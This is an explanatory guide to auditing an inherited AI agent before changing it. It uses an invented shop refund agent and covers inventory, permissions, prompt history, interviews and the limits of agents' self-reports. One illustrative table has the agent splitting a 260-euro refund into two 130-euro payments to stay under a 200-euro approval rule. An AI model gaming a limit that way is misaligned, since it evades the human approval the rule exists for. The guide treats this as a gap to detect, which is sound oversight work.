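# Finding out what a deployed AI agent does before changing it

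## What has to be established before an agent is changed

An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, together with the software around it. A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and on its own it only produces text. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the model writes text in a prescribed format to specify an action, such as looking up an order. A program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then specifies the next action, until the task ends. Companies use agents to answer customers, prepare insurance approvals and sort through faults in computer systems.

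An inherited agent is one whose present owners did not build it, or no longer know why its builders designed it as they did. Before changing it, the owners need to find out what goals it pursues, what steps it takes and what limits apply to it.

The running example is an invented agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. It looks up the order, checks the shop's refund policy, and pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to a person. Its instructions forbid refunds above 200 euros without a person's approval. The employee who wrote the agent has left, and its new owners want to replace its language model. Customer service was the most common main use of agents, at 26.5%, in *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells tools for building agents.

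### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The harness is the agent's instructions and guardrails, and the environment is where the agent runs and what it can reach from there. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) uses "harness" more broadly, for all the software and configuration through which the model receives information, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects things outside itself. The broader definition is better suited to a team taking over an agent because it leaves less out.

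The refund agent uses a commercial model that runs on its supplier's servers, as is usual, while the harness runs on the shop's own machines. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before any customer's message. The agent has tools for finding orders, searching the policy and making payments. Its memory is whatever the harness keeps from one step or one case to the next, which might include notes on a customer's earlier complaints. Permissions determine what the payment system will accept from the agent's account. A trigger, here a submitted refund form, starts each session (one run of the agent from request to end).

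An agent's behaviour comes from its model and harness together. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, solved 48.1% of a set of programming problems when it answered directly and 95.1% inside a loop that let it revise its work. With the loop, it did better than the newer GPT-4 answering directly. Those models are out of date, but Liu also points to a more recent benchmark that holds the tasks fixed, varies only the harness and gets different results. He concludes that the thing to evaluate is the model together with its tools, memory, permissions, loop and recovery procedures. For the shop, this means that replacing the model changes the agent even if the prompt stays the same, and that the new model's published test scores are weak evidence of how it will handle refunds inside the shop's harness.

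### How a team comes to inherit one

Often the person who knew the agent has left. *The Inherited AI System Audit*, a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, describes a handover document that refers readers to a colleague who now works elsewhere, and a 900-line system prompt with sections marked as not to be removed. In other cases, a supplier builds the agent and either hands it over or continues to host it. Liu warns that institutions with few engineers may come to depend on hosted systems that they can hardly inspect, modify or replace.

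A team can also, in effect, inherit its own agent when a supplier retires the model. The team then has to change an agent it had no plans to change, and discovers how much of the harness it no longer understands. *Agent Harness Design* (Anthropic, 2026) says that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Suppose the refund agent checks every date twice because an earlier model used to misread them. With a new model the second check may be useless, or it may still catch errors, and nobody remembers why it is there. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that new models can also break an agent's workflow, so that teams end up running old models alongside new ones.

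The model's supplier usually cannot provide the missing information. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic says it has limited visibility into how its customers build their agents and no reliable way to group the separate requests it receives into sessions.

### Objective, workflow and constraints

The objective is the goal that the agent's choices serve. The workflow is the sequence of steps and decisions that takes the agent from a request to a result. A constraint is a limit on what the agent does or may do. Each has three versions: what somebody intended, what somebody wrote down, and what happens.

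The distinction between these versions comes from work on training. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call them the ideal, the design and the revealed specification. Their example is a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug moved in reasonable time with nothing broken. The designer writes down a formula that penalises slowness and rewards keeping a distance from other objects. The robot then does whatever it does. Rudner and Toner had mathematical training objectives in mind, and a system prompt is a looser thing than a formula, but the same gaps open up. For the refund agent they might look like this (all of it invented):

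| | Intended | Written down | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | Pay justified claims, refuse the others | "Resolve refund requests quickly and politely" | When a claim is doubtful and the customer is impatient, the agent pays |
| Workflow | Find the order, check the policy, decide | The same three steps, in a diagram from the launch | The agent skips the policy check for returning customers |
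| Constraint | No large sum leaves the shop unless a person agrees | No refund above 200 euros without approval | The agent pays a 260-euro claim as two refunds of 130 |

In the last row, the agent followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose. A reviewer who compared the payments with the prompt, without asking what the rule was for, would find nothing wrong.

The top row needs two more terms. The stated objective is the goal given in the agent's documents or instructions. The effective objective is the goal that best predicts the agent's choices when goals conflict. The definition specifies conflict because in most cases different goals lead to the same choice. For example, an agent would give a polite customer with a clear claim the same quick refund whether it was pursuing fairness or speed.

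Such gaps can go unnoticed for a long time. Rudner and Toner describe a tool at Amazon that rated job applicants by their resemblance to people the company had hired before. Its engineers discovered only after several months that it gave lower ratings to résumés with words such as "women's". Sometimes the documents are at fault rather than the behaviour. If the shop's staff once corrected the prompt but didn't update the diagram, the agent may be closer to what the shop wants than the documents are, and a new owner who changes it to match them will make it worse.

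### Five kinds of constraint

What happens to a limit when the owners replace the model depends on what holds the limit in place.

Software enforces some constraints. Pan and colleagues describe agents that can read production systems and report faults but cannot alter anything, and agents with the same access rights as the user they work for. If the shop's payment system rejects any refund above 200 euros that lacks an approval code, the limit will hold with any model, however badly it follows its instructions.

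Other constraints exist only as instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an expense-filing agent whose harness might include an instruction to flag anything over a hundred dollars. As far as the shop's new owners know, their 200-euro rule is also only an instruction. It stays in the prompt when the model changes, but a different model may respond to it differently, and nothing stops a payment when the model gets it wrong.

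Training produces constraints that don't appear in any of the owners' documents. Anthropic trains its models on ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing to ask. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that features of the product may contribute to this. The refund agent may likewise ask a customer which of two orders they mean, even if its prompt doesn't tell it to. Because this habit comes from the model, replacing the model can remove it.

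Other constraints are incidental, meaning nobody chose them. Anthropic notes that the same agent can reach different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone. The refund agent has never paid out in Swedish kronor because the shop has never sold anything in Sweden. A long record without such a payment looks the same as obedience to a rule, but the constraint disappears when the shop opens a Swedish site.

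Finally, a law or contract can limit what an agent may do even if nothing in the agent reflects that limit. According to the tianpan.co post, the strictest limits often have legal reasons that the prompt does not mention. Pan and colleagues found teams whose contracts forbid the model's supplier from training on user data, in one case medical records. If the shop buys its new model from another supplier, it needs such terms again, and it will not learn this by testing the agent.

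One limit can be of several kinds at once. The 200-euro rule might be in the prompt, in the payment system and in an agreement with the shop's insurer. Owners who check only the prompt do not know whether they can safely delete the rule.

### Why reading the code is not enough

Engineers have long inherited software that nobody understands, and they have methods for working out what it does. *From Black Box to Blueprint* (Palanisamy and Thiagarajan, 2025) describes a case from the consultancy Thoughtworks involving more than 650 database tables, 1,200 stored procedures, nearly 350 screens and 45 compiled program libraries, with no source code and no experts left. The engineers followed one business process from end to end. They found the name of a database table in the text of a compiled library and used it to locate the function that used the table. They then traced which functions called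 which, narrowing more than 4,000 functions to about 40 relevant ones. Administrators and users checked the resulting description. The work covered only a small part of the system because the client gave the full project to another firm, and the engineers needed indirect evidence to determine where the process began. But the logic was still in the compiled code, and code of this sort generally takes the same path when given the same input and stored data.

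The refund agent's code specifies which tools exist, which checks the harness makes and what happens when a payment fails, but the model decides whether to pay, refuse or pass the case on. It makes that decision afresh each time, based on instructions in ordinary language and whatever the customer has written. Error logs do not record which sentence of the prompt led to the decision.

The supplier can also update the model while the code stays the same. Changing the model, prompt or retrieved documents can alter failure rates without any obvious change in the code, according to Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, a report on operating data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers.

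An agent's behaviour also varies by chance. *Inference after coding agents* lists several sources of this randomness, among them the random choice of each word fragment and other irregularities in how the computation runs. The agent may therefore refund a doubtful claim one day and refuse the same claim the next, so a few sessions without a breach prove little. If the refund agent broke the 200-euro rule in 2% of the cases where the rule applied, independently each time, the probability of seeing no breach in 50 such cases would be 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%.

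How much of this applies depends on the agent. If developers have fixed the sequence of steps in code and left the model to fill in each one, much of the workflow can be read from the code, as in any other program.

### What agents in production look like

Most of them seem to be of that more legible sort. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues, mainly from the University of California at Berkeley, IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in production and 6 in pilot use. Their main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so individual questions had fewer answers.

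In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a workflow that its developers had laid out in advance. Of the 60 survey respondents who reported how many steps their agents ran before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used off-the-shelf models without further training and steered them by prompt. Among survey respondents, 79% wrote their prompts largely by hand, including those who had a language model help with the drafting. About half of the prompts were shorter than 500 tokens (word fragments), while 12% exceeded 10,000. Interviewees said the very long prompts tend to grow over time as teams add guardrails, exceptions and policy rules.

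This is fairly good news for someone who inherits an agent. Sessions are short enough to read, and much of what distinguishes the agent from other uses of the same model is written in a text the owners have. The problem is evaluation. Of 31 respondents, 74% relied on people to judge the agent's output, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected answers. Those teams used user feedback, expert opinion and live comparisons between versions instead. Someone who takes over from such a team gets no test set and has to learn what counts as a correct refund from the reviewers, who may also have left.

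These percentages deserve some caution because the respondents came through agent-building events and the researchers' own networks. Pan and colleagues themselves ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed rates. The paper appeared in 2026, but its data are about a year old. In LangChain's survey of 1,340 people, from November and December 2025, 57% likewise did not train models further, and human review was again the most common way to judge output, at 59.8%. A useful figure for new owners is that 71.5% of respondents with agents in production could inspect individual steps and tool calls.

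Data from 2026 are less complete. Anthropic examined almost a million tool calls made through its public service and estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way and 0.8% were irreversible. Its own model made those classifications, and the company could not see what happened downstream. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace, which found that people in large firms verify 69% of agents' decisions. The limit of ten steps may become outdated soonest. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

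The number of agents in production is unknown. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) lists surveys that put the share of organisations or respondents with agents in production between 2% and 57%, depending on what each survey counted as production.

### The order of the work

Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, retell a case from Anthropic that supports examining an agent before changing it. Users of Anthropic's research agent complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The team could not tell whether the agent wrote poor search queries, chose poor sources or ran into failing tools, and each fault called for a different repair. The team could locate the failures and address their causes only after it began recording traces, which are time-ordered records of a session's messages, tool calls and results.

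The new owners of an inherited agent have another reason to record a baseline, the measured behaviour of the unchanged agent, while that agent still runs. Once the shop has switched models, it can compare the new agent only with what it recorded of the old one, and it can't record more if the supplier has withdrawn the old model.

The owners start with the steps that take the least effort and don't disturb the agent. They list its parts, permissions and instructions. They question the people who built, used or supervised it, and they question the agent too, although its answers have to be checked. They record what it does and reconstruct the workflow from the traces. Then they run probes, which are inputs constructed to distinguish between two explanations of the agent's behaviour. Probes test which constraints hold and what enforces them, which objective wins when goals conflict, and whether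 the agent does things it does not disclose. They come after the other steps because they depend on what those steps find. Nobody can test whether the agent splits refunds to stay under 200 euros before knowing that there is a 200-euro rule. Probes are also interventions, since a made-up claim sent to the live refund agent can pay out real money, so they belong in a sandbox, a copy of the working environment in which actions have no real effect. Finally, the owners establish a baseline with characterization tests, which record what the agent does now, right or wrong.

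The tianpan.co post recommends starting one step earlier, with the history of past failures, because it holds that every odd section of a prompt guards against one of them. This is one engineer's advice, without data, and "every" is surely too strong, but it fits what Pan and colleagues heard about prompts growing long. Palanisamy and Thiagarajan add two habits from the older craft, confirming each finding in two independent sources and recording where it came from. They also learned to be careful when using language models as assistants. After they accidentally told the model what they hoped to find, its readings of the code began to favor that result, and they had to start again with a clean context. The same could easily happen to a team that asks a model to search the refund agent's traces for split payments.

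The owners change an agent before investigating it only when it is doing damage now. If the refund agent is paying out money it should not, they first cut its access to the payment system, keep every log, and investigate afterwards.

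## Listing the agent's parts, permissions and instructions

An inventory of an agent lists everything involved in its work: the person responsible for it, the events that start it, the model, the instructions, the tools and the accounts they use, the stored memory, and the people and programs that rely on the results. Making the list mostly means reading files, logs and bills. If the inventory leaves something out, the owners will miss it in the later steps too. For example, if they don't know that the refund agent can send emails, they won't check its emails.

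### Agents that nobody has listed

A company may not know about every agent it runs. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and published the results in *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they had not known about, although 68% reported high confidence in their overview of agents. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 59% said they clearly documented what their agents were for. The Alliance's press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) adds that 41% had made such discoveries more than once, most commonly in internal automation or scripting environments and on language-model platforms.

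Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's own analysts processed the answers, but Token Security benefits from a high figure. The press release also overstates the result. According to its headline, 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their systems now, but the respondents reported having discovered such agents during the year, so those agents are no longer unknown. The survey is decent evidence that the problem is common, but weak evidence of how common it is.

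The figure on retirement matters more for a team that has inherited one known agent. An earlier version of the refund agent might still be running on an old server with a working key to the payment system. Its payments would appear in the same records as the current agent's, and the team would blame the wrong program. The team should therefore begin by searching for other agents with access to the same systems, including software that nobody calls an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, an opinion piece, mentions plugins, no-code workflows, features switched on in subscription software, and quick internal scripts.

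### Going through the parts

The harness's code and configuration define what the agent can use, and a few recent traces record what it did use. Most entries come from comparing the two. An item that appears in only one of them needs an explanation.

The owner is the person who can approve a change and who gets the call when the agent fails. If no document names the owner, a good first guess is whoever approves the model supplier's bill, and the next is whoever accepted the last code change. If the list names the wrong person, alerts go unanswered, or somebody objects to a change after it has gone live.

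The triggers that start the agent are in the harness code, in the scheduler that starts programs at set times, and in the settings of other programs that call the agent. Comparing the number of sessions with the number of times the known triggers fired reveals a missing trigger. If the refund agent runs 410 sessions a day but customers submit 380 forms, something else starts the other 30.

The requests that leave the harness are better evidence of which model the agent uses than the configuration is. Suppliers often offer a general name that points to the newest version, so the inventory should record the dated version if the supplier's response contains it. Many agents also use a second model, such as a cheaper one that summarises long messages or one that takes over when the main model is unavailable. An unlisted model tends to appear on the bill, and it can also show as a change in behaviour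 on a day when nobody changed the code.

The harness defines each tool, and the model receives a description of it. The inventory should include these descriptions word for word, because they often contain instructions, such as "use only after checking the order". A tool missing from the inventory shows up as an unfamiliar name in the traces or as an effect with no known cause, such as a customer receiving an email that no listed program sends.

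To find the agent's credentials, the owners look in the store where the company keeps its passwords and keys, and note which account each one opens. If the agent works under an employee's account, its actions and the employee's look alike in the logs. This problem is common enough to be the title of a Cloud Security Alliance survey release, *More Than Two Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions*. Owners who overlook a shared account usually discover it when the employee leaves, the company closes the account and the agent stops.

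The agent's memory may be in a database, in files or in a service that the supplier runs. The owners need to export the contents as well as the list of fields, because they can't tell from a field name like "notes" what has been stored there. If they miss a store of memory, the agent may treat two customers with the same claim differently for reasons that can't be found in the prompt.

The users of the output are the hardest to list, since nothing in the agent identifies them. To find them, the owners have to trace which database tables the agent writes to, which programs read those tables, and who receives its messages. Suppose an accountant's script picks out the word after "Reason:" in the refund agent's notes. Nobody designed the notes for a program to read, so the owners may not learn about the script until a new model writes "Grounds:" instead and the script breaks.

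### Permissions granted and permissions used

An agent's credentials usually permit more than the agent does. Comparing its permissions with its activity shows the owners which unused permissions could do damage and gives them a first outline of the workflow. Large cloud providers have tools that make this comparison for their own services.

On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, a program acts under an identity, and a policy lists the actions that identity may take. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that drafts a policy from an identity's past activity. An administrator selects the identity and a period of up to 90 days. The tool reads the log of the identity's calls to AWS in that period and drafts a policy that permits only the services and actions it used. For some services the draft names only the service, and the administrator has to add the actions. Any permission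 that is in the existing policy but not in the draft has no recorded use in that period. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a tool that makes this comparison automatically, also over at most 90 days, and suggests a narrower set of permissions, which a person must accept or dismiss.

A permission without recorded use may still have been used. The AWS draft leaves out individual actions on stored data, such as reading a file, and the permission to pass a role to another service. Google Cloud warns that its recommendations don't account for some other forms of access control. It also lists separately the cases where one account may act as another, and the owners should count the second account's permissions among the agent's.

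The AWS draft policy can also include too many permissions, because the tool counts attempts that AWS refused. These refusals are valuable to the owners of an inherited agent. Each one shows that something tried to act under the agent's identity and software stopped it, so at least one limit exists outside the prompt. AWS advises against using generated policies for auditing and refers auditors to the underlying log, where the owners should look up each refusal.

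A permission that really has gone unused for 90 days may still be needed. Suppose that every January the refund agent reads the past year's refunds and prepares a summary for the shop's tax adviser. If the owners pick a 90-day window without knowing about this job, the window has about a 25% chance (90/365) of including it. If they withdraw the permission in October, the problem won't appear until January. Wang and Yadav (2019), in *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender*, acknowledge that the window Google's tool uses can miss scheduled jobs that run rarely and the work of people who were on holiday. To address this, Google uses a statistical model that learns which permissions tend to occur together across many customers and predicts which unused ones an account will need. This is sensible for employees in common jobs, but it is probably less useful for a custom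 agent with an odd yearly task, because such an agent resembles few other accounts.

AWS also stores the date on which an identity last tried to use each service, going back at least 400 days, which is long enough to cover any yearly job. But it keeps only the latest date. If the refund agent uses the same storage service every day, yesterday's date replaces the date of January's job, and AWS does not keep such dates for individual reads of stored data. The scheduler and the shop's business calendar (year-end accounts, audits, the weeks after Christmas) are better guides to rare work than any of these tools.

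None of them covers the refund agent's most consequential permission, because the payment provider holds it, not the cloud platform. The owners check that permission by hand, comparing the payment account's settings with its history of payments and rejections.

### When the supplier does not name the model

If a supplier hosts the whole agent, the shop may have no configuration to read, and the supplier may keep the model secret or run a cheaper one than it advertises. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identifies the model from the errors it makes when calling tools and how it repairs them.

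Different model families split the same text into tokens at different points. Zhao and colleagues searched for strings that one family reproduces correctly and others tend to garble, such as an identifier with an invisible character inside it. They tell the agent to pass the string to a tool unaltered. The tool accepts only correctly formatted input, so if the model garbles the string, the tool returns an error. The harness passes the error back, and the model tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. In one example, two Llama 3 models of different sizes made the same first error. The smaller one then often cut the string short and failed again, while the larger one more often rewrote the troublesome character in the permitted form and succeeded.

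Before the test, the researchers run every candidate model through the same procedure to estimate the probability of each first result and the probability that one kind of repair follows another (a Markov chain). To identify the unknown agent, they multiply each candidate's probabilities along each sequence recorded from the agent, take the logarithm, and divide it by the number of repairs so that long sequences don't dominate. They then add up the results for each candidate and choose the one with the highest total.

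The experiment had six candidates: GPT-4o, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and one Mistral model. All except GPT-4o had instructions to claim to be GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues named the right model in 96.0% of trials with 50 strings, 92.8% with ten and 65.2% with one. Guessing would give about 17%, and a classifier based on writing style managed 29.6%. The first result alone gave 66.8% but could not distinguish between two sizes of the same family; the repairs made that possible.

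As published, this calculation always returns one of the six candidates, so the answer will be wrong if the supplier runs a seventh model. All six models date from 2024, and it is not known whether the strings work on versions that the researchers did not profile. The researchers also used one known harness throughout. A supplier's harness that tidies the model's output before it reaches the tool, or ends the session at the first error, would weaken or remove the signal. The shop could therefore use the method to check a supplier's claim if it can run the claimed model and the likely substitutes itself, but not to identify a model without a list of candidates. A contract that obliges the supplier to name the model and announce changes would be cheaper and more reliable.

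### The prompt that production sends

The prompt file in the code repository may differ from the text that the model receives. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), a study of open-source projects, found that developers often split a prompt across several variables and join them only when the program calls the model. Many prompts also have gaps that the program fills at that point with user input, database contents or search results.

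The owners therefore need to record complete requests as they leave the harness. The recordings should cover several kinds of session, since the harness may add some passages only after an error or only for some customers. The owners then trace each passage to its source. Besides the main file, the sources can include a settings page at the supplier, the tool descriptions, the memory, retrieved documents such as the refund policy, and "skills", which are packages of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. According to *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), skills are still rare in code repositories and mostly hold fixed instructions rather than programs. If the owners cannot trace a passage to any source, they have missed a place where the harness assembles the prompt.

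Two records of supposedly the same prompt can differ greatly. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compares the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models with leaked copies. In the published series for the Sonnet models, each new release added or removed 1,319 words on average. In a leaked series over a similar span, the average was 15,049. In the largest update in the leaked series, 10,262 of the 16,946 added words concerned tools and protocols, so the published texts may leave out much of the tool instructions, though nobody can confirm that the leaked copies are accurate. A team that received its prompt in a handover document likewise can't be sure the document is complete until it has compared it with a recorded request.

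### Clauses, dates and incidents

Once the owners have the real text, they go through its history clause by clause. Version-control software records who changed each line, when, and with what message. The messages usually contain little detail. Tafreshipour and colleagues examined 931 commits (saved changes with a message) that altered prompts, and only 204 of the messages mentioned the prompt. Of those, 142 were generic, like "Update prompts". Only the other 62, about 7% of the total, gave any detail about the prompt change. The date is more useful because the owners can use it to choose which weeks of complaints, incident reports and chat messages to search.

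In the same study's sample of 1,262 altered prompts from 243 projects, developers added new parts more than three times as often as they removed old ones. About 60% of the changes to a prompt's parts concerned specific instructions and constraints, while the sentence that sets the core task changed only twice. So the opening line of an inherited prompt is probably as old as the agent, and the rules below it have accumulated since. Some of these rules may conflict. One project's prompt included a requirement that chapters be "not short" and, further down, the instruction "Keep it short!". The owners can at least use the prompt's history to see which of two conflicting instructions is newer.

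These data end in August 2024 and come from popular open-source projects, many of which were not agents. Later studies of coding agents, which read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, had similar findings. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers had changed between 59% and 67% of these files in more than one commit. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a census of popular repositories in which 74% of the instructions had no stated reason, and a study in which developers said they changed rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, usually by adding a prohibition.

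The tianpan.co advice to assume that every strange clause was added because of a past failure therefore has some support, at least for coding agents. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) describes a newcomer deleting phrases that look odd and bringing back the defects they prevented. The paper is a catalogue and gives no figures on how often this happens. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) uses the term "prompt debt" for prompts that have no owners or tests and contain phrasings whose purpose nobody remembers.

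Here is an invented example of the matching for the refund agent. Someone added the clause "Never mention delivery dates" to the prompt in March 2025, with the message "update prompt". In the same week, a customer complained about a delivery date that the agent had made up. The complaint probably explains the clause, but a busy shop gets complaints every week, so some complaint will fit almost any date. A second source would settle it, perhaps the former developer if the owners can reach them. The match is much stronger for "Write amounts without a currency sign", which someone added two days after the accounting program rejected a batch of refunds, because the error report includes a euro sign. The owners find nothing that explains "Do not thank the customer twice".

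The owners record each clause of the prompt with its date, likely purpose and the evidence for that purpose. They leave clauses of unknown purpose in the prompt for now and mark them for later tests, in which they remove one clause at a time in a sandbox.

New owners are tempted to tidy up long prompts, and practitioners' guides encourage this, for instance by recommending that the instruction file for Anthropic's coding agent stay under about 300 lines. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that no controlled comparison had validated such guidance by varying one feature at a time. Someone who follows this advice and shortens the refund prompt risks removing a safeguard without a demonstrated benefit.

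Knowing why a clause was written is still no evidence that it works. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules in coding agents' instruction files about which parts of a program may use which others. In 33 cases (18%), the code already broke the rule when the rule was written, and nearly all of those rules stayed broken. But they estimate that only 2.2% of the files' statements about where things are were wrong. The rules often described the program that the team wanted. Similarly, the 200-euro clause is good evidence that somebody at the shop wanted a limit, but it gives little indication of whether the agent has ever kept to it.

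### The refund agent's inventory

After a few days, the shop's list might look like this. Everything in it is invented.

| Part | What the owners found | Where they found it | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | The head of customer service | Approval of the model supplier's bill | Who may change the refund policy |
| Triggers | The refund form; a tax summary every January | Harness code; scheduler | What starts about 30 other sessions a day |
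| Model | A commercial model under its general name; a smaller one for summaries | Recorded requests; the bill | Which dated version runs |
| Prompt | A main file, four tool descriptions, extracts from the policy, the customer's memory record | Recorded requests | The purpose of nine clauses |
| Tools | Order search, policy search, payment, email | Harness code; traces | Why the launch diagram omits email |
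| Credentials | The agent's own payment account; an employee's account for the order database | Password store | Which order searches were the employee's |
| Memory | Notes on earlier cases; a field that tags 212 customers "VIP" | Export of the memory database | Who sets the tag, and what it changes |
| Users of the output | Customers, service staff, the accounting program, the tax adviser | Database access logs; email recipients | Whether anyone reads the notes on refused claims |

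No document explains the "VIP" field, the word does not occur in the main prompt file, and a search of the harness code finds no rule that depends on it. However, the harness copies each customer's memory record into the request, so the model reads the tag whenever one of these 212 customers asks for a refund. A language model has seen the term "VIP" many times in its training and may well treat such a customer more generously without being told to. The tag might also explain why some returning customers' claims skip the policy check.

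The dates on the tags can narrow down where they came from. If all 212 date from one afternoon, somebody probably imported a list, perhaps for a marketing campaign that ended long ago. If they appeared one at a time, each at the end of a session, the agent has been writing them, and a new model may apply different standards or stop writing them. In either case, the owners don't change the field until they have tested the same claim with and without the tag.

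## Asking people, and asking the agent

After the inventory, the refund agent's owners still have questions they can't answer from the files, such as who tags customers as "VIP" and what starts thirty extra sessions a day. People at the shop may know. The owners can also ask the agent, which is quick and easy and nearly always produces an answer. But an agent's self-report (anything it says about its own goals, rules, tendencies or completed work) is weaker evidence than a candid colleague's account. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how weak it is.

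### Whom to interview, and about what

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that works out what a system has to do, and interviews are one of its oldest methods. According to *LLMREI* (2025), analysts prepare by identifying the people concerned, setting a goal for each interview and writing questions. In a semi-structured interview, they start from those questions but depart from them when an answer calls for it. This format suits an inherited agent because the owners already know some of their questions, such as what the nine unexplained clauses are for, but can't yet know the rest.

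They should talk to the people who built the agent, supervise it, use it or work with its output. For the shop, the list might look like this (all invented):

| Person | What they probably know | A question to start with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The former developer | Why the odd clauses are in the prompt | "Which line would you be most nervous about deleting?" |
| Service staff who take over cases | Where the agent goes wrong, and how they work around it | "Tell me about the last decision you reversed." |
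| A customer who made several claims | What the agent asks for, and what persuades it | "What happened after you sent the form?" |
| The accountant | Which details of the output other work depends on | "What do you do with the agent's notes?" |

*When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026) describes interviews about an old system due for modernisation. The interviewers asked first about the person's role, daily work and involvement with the system, and only then about its problems. They wanted to reduce the imbalance of power and keep the conversation on what the person knew first-hand. They wrote a separate guide for each group and kept the questions broad and open. Starting this way matters at the shop too, since service staff may suspect that the new owners are looking for someone to blame.

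*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) lists overly generic questions among the known faults of requirements interviews. If you ask people "How does the agent handle refunds?", they will probably give you the three steps of the launch diagram. Asking them about one case they remember brings out the detail that the diagram leaves out.

To learn the reason for a clause, the owners can ask what would go wrong without it. They can later test a predicted failure in a sandbox, whereas asking "Why is this here?" invites a justification. Bringing the clause's date and the complaints from that week also helps. To find exceptions, they can ask which customers or claims get different treatment, and when staff would be surprised to see the agent follow its own rule.

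Much of the useful material comes from follow-up questions, which clarify an ambiguous answer, check a claim or open a topic nobody had planned to discuss. For example, a member of the service staff might mention that "the regulars go through faster". An interviewer who asks who counts as a regular, instead of moving on to the next prepared question, might learn where the 212 "VIP" tags came from.

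It is better to interview people separately at first. If the developer and the service staff both remember the same incident without hearing each other's account, their accounts are closer to two independent sources. Disagreements are useful too, but in a joint meeting people tend to smooth them over before anyone writes them down.

### Where people's accounts go wrong

People often cannot put what they know into words. An experienced member of the service staff may recognise a doubtful claim at once but be unable to state a rule for it. The owners can instead give her twenty old claims to sort, then change one detail of a claim at a time and see when her decision changes.

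People also construct reasons after the fact without noticing it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with shared theories about why anyone would choose something, since onlookers who had made no choice tended to offer the same explanations. So if the former developer gives a sensible reason for a clause she wrote two years ago, she may be remembering it or working out why a person would write such a clause. The owners can tell which from an old message or error report.

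People describing their work also tend to describe the official procedure. A supervisor at the shop may sincerely say that he reads every case before approving a large refund, while the log shows approvals four seconds apart. People's interests can also shape what they say. The developer may defend her design, and a supplier may describe its agent in whatever way helps it keep the contract.

Interviewers also distort what they hear. *LLMREI* warns that analysts may unconsciously favour information that fits what they already know. New owners who have just read the launch diagram are likely to hear the answers as confirming it.

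### How an agent differs from a candid colleague

Suppose the owners ask why a claim was refused in March. A colleague who handled it might remember, though memories fade and people fill the gaps with plausible detail. A model retains nothing from the session, so unless the harness stored a record and sends it back, the model can only produce a reason that fits the question. Even with the record, it reads what happened much as an outsider would.

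Neither people nor agents can be assumed to know their own reasons, as the stocking experiment shows for people. When a model explains a decision, it generates more text, and nothing guarantees that whatever led to the decision also shapes the explanation. The experiments below disagree about whether models have some access to what drives their choices.

With a colleague, the person who made the decision is also the person who answers. With an agent this may not be so. The supplier may have updated the model since March. An owner who opens an ordinary chat window with the same model is questioning it without the refund agent's prompt, tools and memory, and so is asking about a different system. Smaller differences can matter as well. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, report that Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about its record of misusing tools when its reasoning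 mode was on, and refused the same question when it was off. (In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.)

The wording of a question affects people's answers, and it can affect models' answers drastically. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about the same tendencies in two formats. In one, the model rated how well a statement described it, and in the other it chose what it would do in a short scenario. How the models ranked in one format was unrelated to how they ranked in the other, with a mean correlation of −0.07.

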